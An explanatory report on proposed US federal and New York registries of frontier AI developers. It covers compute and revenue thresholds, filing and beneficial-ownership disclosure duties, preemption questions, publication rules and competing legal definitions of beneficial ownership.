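# Federal registries of frontier AI developers and beneficial-ownership disclosure: what they would reveal and how they would be enforced

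## What is a registry of frontier AI developers, and where does the proposal stand?

A registry of frontier AI developers is an official list of the organisations that train the largest AI models. To register, an organisation files a statement with a government body giving its names, offices, contacts and, in the American versions of 2026, its owners. The United States has no federal registry, but the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would create one in the Department of Commerce. New York has already enacted a nearly identical filing requirement in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

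A company's beneficial owners are the people or bodies that actually own or control a stake in it, regardless of whose name is on the share register. The company's name alone may not reveal them, because its shares can be held by another company, a trust or a fund that pools many investors under a single name.

### Training compute and the 10^26 line

Both the federal bill and the New York law start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts by repeatedly running data through the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The count covers the original training run and any substantial later training by the developer.

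A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to do this, and 29,000 such chips would take a hundred days. Much of the threshold's appeal is that very few organisations can pay for this much compute, so universities and small firms are spared without a list of exemptions. A developer can also calculate the compute before training starts, while nobody can know for sure what a model can do until it has been trained.

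The computing threshold becomes a weaker guide to danger as developers find ways to get the same capability from less computing, which is a reason to lower it over time. The bill would let the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The Under Secretary would still have to consider efficiency gains at each review.

Even so, 10^26 has become something of a convention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it for a federal reporting duty, and a Utah bill, HB 286, used it too. The bill died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

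### Why regulate the organisation

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative to model-based compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They preferred to trigger regulation by a feature of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. They thought that rules based on the properties of a single model would age badly as training methods changed. They also thought that much of the risk comes from what a company does across all its work, including how it guards its weights and how it uses models internally before any release.

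The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. An organisation becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold. Its revenue and spending on AI determine whether it is a large frontier developer, and only large frontier developers must register. A company with ten frontier models would file a single statement about itself. This is the only arrangement that makes much sense for ownership, since a model has no shareholders and the people who could direct its use do so through the company.

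### Registry, model registry and licence

People use the word "registry" for rather different things, and the differences matter for how much power the government gets.

An organisation joins a developer registry by filing a statement. Officials check that the statement has been filed, but do not judge whether the organisation should be allowed to operate. A model registry works the same way, except that the developer files an entry for each model, typically with technical details such as its size and training data. A licence is a permission that an official can refuse and can usually revoke.

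H.R. 9925 would set up a registry of developers but no central register of models. Frontier developers would publish a report on each new frontier model on their own websites. Independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the very largest developers, would need a licence from the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could grant one only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke it if, for example, the applicant's plan turned out to be materially misleading. The bill requires no such findings about developers, which would only have to file and pay a fee to register.

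The registry resembles a licence in one respect. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file. The Under Secretary would prescribe the form of the statement, but the bill has no procedure for a filing that the Under Secretary considers defective. An official could use that gap to hold up a company he disliked.

Section 8 of the bill limits the scope for this. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. No federal official could use any other procedure to restrict a model on that ground. An Under Secretary who rejected a filing because the developer's model seemed about to cause a catastrophe would be acting unlawfully,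 and the developer could sue. A rejection on some other pretext would not violate section 8, though it might well violate ordinary administrative law.

### From registering models to registering companies

The early American proposals were for model registries. In July 2023 the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, the Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Governments were debating how to regulate large models without a reliable way of knowing which ones existed or what they could do. The three wanted developers to supply that information as a first step, before anyone settled on heavier rules.

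Hadfield returned to the idea in 2024 with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng, in *AI Model Registries*. They compared registries in other high-impact industries and recommended that an entry for a frontier model include its architecture and size, the compute and data used in training, and the results of safety evaluations. They also wanted businesses dealing with AI developers to check for registration and work only with registered models, which would give developers a commercial reason to register.

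Both proposals focused mainly on information about the model. The 2026 bill instead covers the company's identity and ownership, and leaves technical information to other filings. The form is therefore much shorter and takes little technical expertise to read. But the case for a model registry does not automatically apply to an ownership registry. Knowing that a fund holds 6 percent of a developer does not help anyone judge whether the developer's latest model can assist in building a weapon. So an ownership filing has to be justified on other grounds, such as exposing foreign influence or conflicts of interest.

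### The federal bills of 2026

The registration duty arrived in Congress late and with little publicity. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It had four co-sponsors from the two parties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no duty to register or disclose owners. The closest provision is a pilot programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to design a template for documenting AI models, with a space for the developer's identity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws and identifies requirements on transparency, incident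 reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, but it does not mention registration either.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill grew out of the June framework. It dropped the June draft's workforce and education chapters, kept the frontier-model rules, and added a registration requirement that includes the names of beneficial owners. The requirement most likely came from New York, since the two texts match closely. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI developers, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill builds on state regulation in many ways.

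Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has her own draft, which includes a public registry of foreign AI developers. It differs from a registry of frontier developers because it would list companies by where they come from, so large American developers would not appear on it, however big their models were. The list also would not, by itself, reveal foreign money in American developers. That would require an ownership clause.

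### Where the FRONTIER Act stands in December 2026

H.R. 9925 is in committee. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action as of September 9. The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's duty begins, and supporters will then have to reintroduce it.

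Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. According to that report, the new version would displace only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

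Trahan published an outline of the revision on November 19, but the full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither that article nor Lau and colleagues' account of the Politico report mentions the registry or the ownership clause. This is weak evidence either way, because reporters write about changes and would have little reason to mention a clause that was kept. The reported changes would all leave developers with more to disclose or more state law to obey, so a quiet deletion of the registry seems somewhat unlikely. Still, the survival of the ownership clause has not been confirmed, and the wording Congress votes on may differ from the July version.

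### What preemption would do to New York's registry

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the most contested part of every recent federal AI proposal. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Preemption matters in practice for a federal registry because New York's registry will be running before a federal one could exist. The three versions of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal would treat preemption differently.

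| Version | State rules that would give way | How long | Federal registry in the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, June 4 | Any that specifically target the development of AI models | Three years | None listed |
| H.R. 9925, July 23 | New substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting | No expiry | Yes, starting a year after enactment |
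| Trahan's outline, November 19 | Those less protective than the federal law | Not reported | Not reported |

**The June draft** would probably have preempted New York's registry. That registry bars a company from developing a frontier model until it files a statement, which is hard to describe as anything but a law about AI development. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's language could preempt all three existing state laws on frontier developers. The draft had no registration duty of its own, so preemption would have meant three years with no ownership filing at either the state or federal level. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it net-negative as written because of the preemption clause. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) urged Congress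 to fix the clause.

**H.R. 9925 as introduced** is a closer call. Its preemption clause, section 9, covers three subjects and does not mention owners, addresses or contact points under any of them. The transparency heading covers how a developer handles catastrophic risk, what its tests found, and the characteristics of its models that bear on such risk, none of which includes a list of shareholders. The auditing heading does mention "registration" once, in a list of approvals that a state might require "as a condition of, or in connection with" developing a model, and that sounds much like New York's rule. But the heading as a whole deals with assessment or verification by someone other than the developer, and with requirements that relate to mitigating catastrophic risk. A company's own account of who owns it does not fit easily under either.

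The sponsors' intentions count against New York. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill names New York's RAISE Act as one of the clause's targets, alongside California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, but doesn't specify which of their provisions would be preempted. New York could also argue that its duty is not a "new" obligation if it predates the federal law, but this argument looks weak because section 9 would stop states from enforcing such laws as well as from adopting them. On the wording alone, New York seems to have the better case for keeping its ownership filing, though a developer that preferred not to file would still have enough of an argument to sue.

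If New York lost that lawsuit, there would be a gap, because Section 9 would bind the states from enactment, while large frontier developers would have at least a year before their first federal filing. According to Capitol Releases, AVERI has asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, attacked a three-year preemption provision in what it calls the Frontier AI Act. The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The July clause in H.R. 9925 would displace fewer state laws but has no end date.

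Under the November outline's floor preemption, the federal law sets a minimum, so more protective state laws would stand and weaker ones would give way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the outline this way and raises the problem of who decides which laws are more protective. That would be hard to decide for the registry because the New York and federal filing duties are so alike. If a court compared the RAISE Act with the federal law as a whole, the survival of New York's ownership filing could depend on the strength of the state's incident-reporting rules, which have nothing to do with ownership. If the court went clause by clause, it would have to weigh small differences in who must file and which owners they must name. If Trahan's final text has no registry, New York's would have no federal counterpart to be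 weaker than and would presumably stand.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggested a simpler route at the December panel. Congress could write a strong federal law and leave direct conflicts with state law to ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state law yields if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal one. Keith also reports the industry's objection, from Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that differing state requirements are costly for companies operating nationwide. That objection has some force for audits and product rules but much less for a registry, where obeying both laws would mean sending two similar forms to two offices.

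The Trump administration has also been trying to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. Butler argues that a president has no authority to cancel state law by order. Whether the administration can displace state laws this way remains largely untested, because Colorado, as Broadband Breakfast notes, rewrote its AI Act before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

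## What would a developer have to file, and which developers would have to?

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the disclosure statement that a large frontier developer would file with the Under Secretary. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, published by the State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires large frontier developers to file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's bank and insurance regulator. The two differ most in how they define a large developer.

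| | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | New York, section 1428 |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, counting affiliates | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates |
| First filing | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later | January 1, 2027; no grace period |
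| Barred without a current statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | The same, if wholly or partly in New York |
| Names and addresses | All business names, head office, every US office | All business names, head office, every New York office |
| Owners of a private company | 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years | The same |
| Owners of a listed company | 50 percent or more, now | The same |
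| Contacts | Three | Three |
| Renewal | Every year, or by the date of a material change or the transfer of a frontier model | Every two years, or on a material change or the transfer of a frontier model |
| Fee | Covers the cost of the registry | Covers a share of the cost of the whole RAISE Act |
| Published | List of filers, without contact information | The same |

### The ban on working without a statement

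Both laws ban a developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its fee. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties to use, modify or copy, unless the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. Neither law defines "develop" or "operate". In their ordinary sense, these words cover training a model and running it in-house, so a company that has never released anything could still have to register.

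Unlike New York's law, the federal bill gives developers time to prepare. New York also tests revenue by calendar year, so a company that first passed $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027. It needs a statement on file immediately, quite possibly before its 2026 revenue figures are final.

The two laws also treat a developer's first big training run differently. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a person who has started training a model is a frontier developer if they intend to use more than 10^26 operations. The federal bill also covers a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but it doesn't mention intent, and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer a third of the way through its first such run could argue that no frontier model exists yet.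 That argument probably fails, because it would make the word "initiated" redundant, but New York's wording avoids it.

### What goes in the statement

The names and addresses are the least interesting part of the filing, and most are already public. Officials may use the three contacts most, because an official who learns that a model's weights are missing needs a phone number more than a list of shareholders. The primary contact is responsible for receiving government inquiries.

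Under the first part of the ownership clause, a developer that is a private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it. Who counts as an owner depends on what "beneficially" means. The list can have at most twenty names, unless the law treats two people as owners of the same shares. It could also be empty, because 21 investors with equal stakes would each own only about 4.8 percent.

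The look-back adds anyone who crossed the 5 percent line in the preceding five years and has since fallen below it, even if they sold no shares. For example, if a laboratory issued so many new shares that an early investor's stake shrank from 10 percent to 4 percent, the investor would be listed as a former owner for five years.

The two laws require a list of current "persons or entities" but a list of former "persons" only. This could matter in New York, where the definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. A developer must name a foreign government that holds 6 percent of it today, because that government is an entity, but could leave out one that sold its 6 percent last year, because a government is arguably not a person. If the look-back is meant to show who has had influence over a developer, the omission is strange and most likely accidental.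 A government-owned investment company would be a harder case, since it is both a company and an arm of the state.

The required list gives owners' names but not the size of their stakes, so an investor could go from 6 percent to 45 percent without changing it. Neither law mentions an owner's nationality or country of residence, which would be obvious things to ask about if the worry is foreign influence. New York can easily fix this, since its statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The federal bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe only the statement's "form and manner", and a developer could reasonably object that this doesn't cover a question about nationality.

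For a listed company, the threshold rises to 50 percent and the look-back no longer applies. Few listed companies have a majority owner, so most would leave this part of the form blank. A developer that had named eight investors while private could name none after selling its shares to the public. The drafters may have thought the information was available elsewhere, because federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to report publicly. But those reports go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so registry staff would have to look them up.

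### Renewal and fees

A federal statement would last one year, and a New York statement lasts two. Under either law, a developer must file a new one sooner if a frontier model changes hands or there is a "material change" to the information on file. A change of hands would seem to include a reorganisation that moves a model from one subsidiary to another. Neither law defines "material", but a new 5 percent shareholder would surely count, while a new branch office probably wouldn't, even though the form lists every office.

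Under the strict federal deadline, the developer would have to renew "not later than the date of" the change, so a company that closed a funding round on a Friday would have to file by that Friday. This is merely inconvenient for a funding round, since the company's lawyers know the date in advance. Meeting the deadline is much harder when one fund sells its stake to another, or when a fund itself comes under new control, because the developer might not hear of it for weeks. A 30-day grace period would make very little difference to the government.

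The federal and New York fees pay for different things. The federal fee would cover the cost of running section 4(k), which involves receiving a few forms and publishing a list. New York divides the full cost of administering the RAISE Act, including the work on safety incidents, among large frontier developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this fee was absent from earlier versions of the bill and from California's law. California does not require a disclosure statement either, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

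*Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, from the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, puts the state budget for implementing the law at $10.4 million. If ten companies split that equally, each would pay just over $1 million, or about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. The largest developers may end up paying most of it, though, because the statute makes the shares "pro rata" without defining what they are proportional to.

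### The two size tests

A developer meets the federal test if, over the preceding 36 months, it both had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That averages about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of spending a year. The spending can be on any AI, and it includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. It counts whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years, so a company couldn't lower its total by choosing one treatment over the other. The developer would have to repeat the test on the first day of each month.

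New York's only test is revenue, which must exceed $500 million in a single year. All revenue counts, including money from products unrelated to AI.

Both laws count the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), and the federal bill also counts their AI spending. Otherwise, a large group could put its AI work in a small subsidiary and stay off the list.

### Four cases

A laboratory that had raised billions from investors, had no product, and had spent $3 billion on AI development in three years would not have to register federally. It would meet the spending half of the federal test three times over but fail the revenue half. It would not have to register in New York either, so no official would have a list of its owners. As a frontier developer, it would still have to report critical safety incidents under both laws, and would have to publish a transparency report if it deployed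 a model.

Even in this case, the laboratory might have to register, because the federal bill does not define gross revenue. If it kept $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest, it would earn $120 million over the 36 months, well above the $50 million line. Accountants usually report such a company's interest separately from its revenue, so the laboratory has the better argument that the interest doesn't count. Still, it would be odd for registration to depend on this accounting question, which a one-sentence definition in the bill would settle.

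A mid-sized firm with $60 million of revenue and $1.2 billion of AI spending over the same three years would exceed both federal thresholds and have to register. If it first met the test on May 1, with the registry already running, its statement would be due by July 30. New York would not require a statement, because the firm could not have taken in $500 million in any one of those years. The laboratory with no product would not have to file, although it spends more than twice as much as this firm.

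A subsidiary of a large group is more complicated. Suppose it sells nothing to outsiders and has spent $700 million on a frontier model. The rest of the group has spent $2 billion on AI and has had $90 billion of revenue over three years, including $30 billion last year. Together they have $90 billion of revenue and $2.7 billion of AI spending, so the subsidiary must register federally. The group's $30 billion of revenue last year is also more than enough to meet New York's revenue threshold.

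The federal definition of an affiliate, however, mentions only control "through an intermediary", while New York's covers a company that controls another, or is under its control, "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal definition would leave out a parent that holds the subsidiary's shares itself, and the parent's billions might not count. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. The bill has others, such as cross-references to lettered subsections in a list of definitions that is numbered. A court would probably read the clause sensibly, but Congress should still fix it.

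The subsidiary would also have trouble working out which owners to name. If its parent is listed on a stock exchange, the rule for developers with a listed parent requires it to name owners of 50 percent or more. But the subsidiary's own shares do not trade, so it also looks like a "privately or closely held" developer, which must name owners of 5 percent or more. Neither law specifies which rule applies. The subsidiary would name only its parent under the 50 percent rule, but under the 5 percent rule it might also have to name someone who owns 7 percent of the parent, depending on how much indirect ownership "beneficially own" covers. The drafters presumably wanted the 50 percent rule to apply, since otherwise they had little reason to mention listed parents.

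Finally, a foreign developer with customers in the United States might have worldwide revenue of $1.8 billion over three years, including $700 million last year, and have spent $1.6 billion on AI. The federal bill covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which includes selling to Americans from abroad. The revenue test does not separate American sales from other sales. But the bill counts spending only if the developer paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce", and wages that a foreign company pays its engineers at home may not qualify. If $600 million of the $1.6 billion went to American chip and cloud companies and the rest was spent at home, the developer could claim to be $400 million short of the threshold. American developers could hardly make this argument, so the bill may be weakest on foreign developers, whose owners are the least known to officials.

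New York has no spending test and would cover this developer as long as its model is deployed or operating at least partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms that the location of a company's headquarters does not alone determine whether the law applies. A foreign developer that puts its weights online for anyone to download might also be covered, since deployment includes making a model available for copying.

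If such a developer ignored the law, its model could keep running on American servers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that companies that only use, license or host other people's models are not frontier developers. They have nothing to file, and section 1428 does not stop them from hosting a model whose developer never registered. New York also exempts academic research by its accredited colleges and universities, as well as the Empire AI consortium, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

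### Who is left out, and whether that could change

At the chip speed used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company could therefore train a frontier model for about a seventh of the $1 billion that triggers federal registration. A retail group with $2 billion of annual revenue and $300 million of AI spending could do it, and would have to register in New York but not with the Under Secretary. Its model might not be very dangerous, since several laboratories spend far more than this, but the group would still be a frontier developer that was not on any federal list.

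The Under Secretary could not add it, because the revenue and spending thresholds, like the computing threshold, could only go up. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final version was published. The review is supposed to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but if it found a dangerous developer below the thresholds, only Congress could add that developer. Inflation will push a few more companies over the dollar thresholds, while cheaper training will let others stay under them.

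One proposed amendment to the bill would extend registration to every frontier developer, whatever its size. This would cover laboratories with no revenue, where an ownership filing would be most useful. Such a laboratory has no customers, so its investors are probably the main outside influence on it, and because its shares don't trade, nobody else publishes a list of those investors. Cost is a weak objection, because a developer that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to complete a short form, and Congress could extend section 4(k) without also imposing the yearly audit that large frontier developers face.

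The stronger objection is that a young laboratory may not want rivals to learn from a public list that it has begun training at this scale. Congress could address this by delaying publication for small developers while still requiring them to file.

New York may act first, with a test based on spending. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would extend the state's law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue. The bill would cover the $3 billion laboratory and the mid-sized firm, but the retail group's $300 million would not be enough on its own. It would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings.

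### What the public would see

Both laws require the government to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, leaving out their contact information. Neither says plainly whether the list includes the owners' names.

On the narrow reading, the public gets only a list of companies, which is the ordinary meaning of "a list of large frontier developers". The federal and New York texts both require developers to publish a whole document, their safety framework, on their websites. If the drafters had also wanted to publish the names of private investors, some of them individuals, they would probably have said so.

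On the broad reading, the public gets everything in the statement except the contacts. A bare list of company names would never have included contact details, so excluding them is pointless unless the rest of the statement is published, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make words redundant. The argument is a little stronger in New York, where the exclusion refers specifically to paragraph (d), on contacts, and not to the adjacent paragraph (c), on owners. The federal exclusion refers to contact information anywhere in the statement, which might include office addresses.

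The narrow reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail. Drafters often exclude things out of caution, and an agency can publish more later but cannot take back a confidential shareholder list once it is public. But neither text forbids publishing the owners. New York's office could settle the question more easily, since section 1429 allows it to consider additional publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Under Secretary would have a vaguer power to regulate the procedures for publications and submissions.

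If the owners were not on the list, a journalist could still request the disclosure statements under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to agency records, subject to exemptions. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would exempt independent verification organisations' reports and supporting materials, but not disclosure statements, so the developer would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions. One protects confidential commercial information. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, it applies at least where a company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Many private companies keep their shareholder lists private, so much would depend on what assurance the Under Secretary had given. If the form warned filers that the government might release owners'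 names, this exemption would be much harder to use. A separate exemption for personal privacy could protect an individual investor, but not a fund.

New York's Freedom of Information Law is probably more favourable to the journalist. Apart from the exemption for trade secrets, its main commercial exemption applies only if disclosure would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position. A developer would have to explain how a rival could hurt it by learning that a certain fund owns 7 percent, which is difficult if newspapers have already reported the investment. The RAISE Act exempts from that law incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use, but not disclosure statements. Because the legislature evidently considered confidentiality when it wrote those exemptions, the omission suggests that ownership filings get no special protection. Individual owners could still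 invoke the state's privacy exemption.

### What New York has done so far

New York added the filing duty, section 1428, when it amended the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The DFS office that receives the statements is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On September 21, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff had already begun work on the law.

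Registration becomes mandatory on January 1, 2027, when section 1428 takes effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that the state opened an online RAISE Portal on November 10 and told large frontier developers to register "by January 1, 2027". Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes registration as mandatory from November 2026, with the law's other duties following on January 1. That is not quite right, because November is only when filing became possible. A developer that has not filed by January 1 is in breach if it is working on a frontier model in New York.

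The rules are less advanced than the portal. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS has broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. National Law Review mentions DFS guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal-use risk, but no regulation on the disclosure statement. A useful regulation would define a material change, specify which rule applies to the private subsidiary of a listed company, and say whether the office intends to publish owners' names. Without one, the first filers will have to decide the first two questions themselves, and their lawyers will presumably choose the answers that disclose less.

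Developers also have to decide whether the law covers them. According to Bot Mutiny, the state's announcement named no companies, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. The Paypers also reports that the state may take action against companies that don't register, and that a spokesperson declined to give details. Vivek Mohan, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, told Cybersecurity Law Report that he expected DFS to enforce the filing and fee requirements vigorously because they are more clear-cut than much of the RAISE Act.

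## Who counts as a beneficial owner?

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require a private developer to name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, but it does not define "beneficially own", "interest" or "control". A regulator or court would have to borrow a definition from another body of law, and the possible definitions would produce very different lists of owners. For shares held by a fund, the beneficial owner could be the manager who votes them, the investors whose money bought them, or nobody.

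Without a definition, a developer could also try a very narrow reading. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a foreign state did not own a company it held through other companies. The Court counted only shares that the state held directly, partly because other statutes expressly mention indirect ownership and the statute at issue did not. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention it either. A developer could therefore list a fund as its owner without naming a foreign government that had supplied nearly all of the fund's money. The government could reasonably respond that "beneficially" adds nothing if Congress only meant the name on the share register, but litigating the question would cost much more than writing a one-paragraph definition.

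### Five existing tests

| Test | Who can be an owner | Size of stake | Control without that stake | Stakes held through others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 13d-3 | People and entities | More than 5 percent of a class of listed voting shares | Not covered | Belong to whoever can vote or sell the shares |
| Bank due diligence rule | Individuals | 25 percent of equity | One senior manager | Multiplied along the chain |
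| Corporate Transparency Act | Individuals | 25 percent of ownership interests | Anyone with substantial control | Usually multiplied |
| UK significant control | Individuals, governments and some companies | More than 25 percent of shares or votes | Power over most of the board, or significant influence | Counted in full through a majority stake, otherwise not at all |
| EU regulation, from July 2027 | Individuals | 25 percent of shares, votes or other ownership interests | Control by any other means | Multiplied, then added up across chains |

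The bill's 5 percent figure probably comes from the duty to report large stakes in listed companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created that duty in 1968, in section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, because a bidder could build a large stake before other shareholders knew a takeover was coming.

A takeover depends on who can vote the shares or sell them to the bidder. Rule 13d-3 (*Determination of beneficial owner* in the eCFR) therefore covers anyone who has or shares either power, directly or indirectly, even through an informal understanding, regardless of who would profit from the shares. Two people who share the power to vote a 10 percent stake each beneficially own 10 percent, so a list compiled this way could have more than twenty names.

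Banks use a different test, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) wrote because banks did not have to know who was behind their corporate customers. According to FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), this gap let criminals and kleptocrats use the financial system anonymously. A bank must now identify each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of a customer's equity, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive. That makes between one and five people, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* (2026), and the customer may not name a nominee in place of the real owner.

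The bank rule also has exceptions that would work badly in an AI registry. Under the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, if a regulated bank or a registered investment company holds 25 percent or more of the customer, nobody has to identify any individual behind that stake. This makes sense for fighting crime, because another regulator already supervises the institution, but much less sense for finding out whose money is behind a developer.

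The Corporate Transparency Act (CTA), a 2021 federal law, targeted shell companies. Most large frontier developers would have been exempt because it excluded businesses with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million of American sales and an American office. The CTA defines a beneficial owner more broadly than the banks' definition does, as any individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. Under FinCEN's regulations, the people with substantial control include senior officers and anyone who can appoint or remove a majority of the board or has substantial influence over important decisions. FinCEN has since limited the reporting duty to companies formed abroad and their non-US owners, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US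 Companies and US Persons* (2026), but a regulator could still copy the definition.

Since 2016, the UK has required most companies to identify their "people with significant control", both to deter financial crime and to let the public see who is behind a company. Under the Companies Act 2006, a person qualifies if they hold more than 25 percent of the shares or of the votes, have the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board, or have the right to exercise, or actually exercise, significant influence or control over the company. People who control a trust or partnership that would itself meet one of these conditions also qualify.

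The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from July 10, 2027. It is aimed at much the same people as the American bank rule, but a company must always assess both ownership and control, and assess them separately. An individual with 25 percent of the shares, votes or rights to profits is a beneficial owner. So is an individual with no shares who controls the company through veto rights, an agreement with other owners or a nominee. For types of company with a high risk of money laundering, the European Commission can lower the ownership threshold, normally to 15 percent or less.

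### FinCEN's November 2026 proposal

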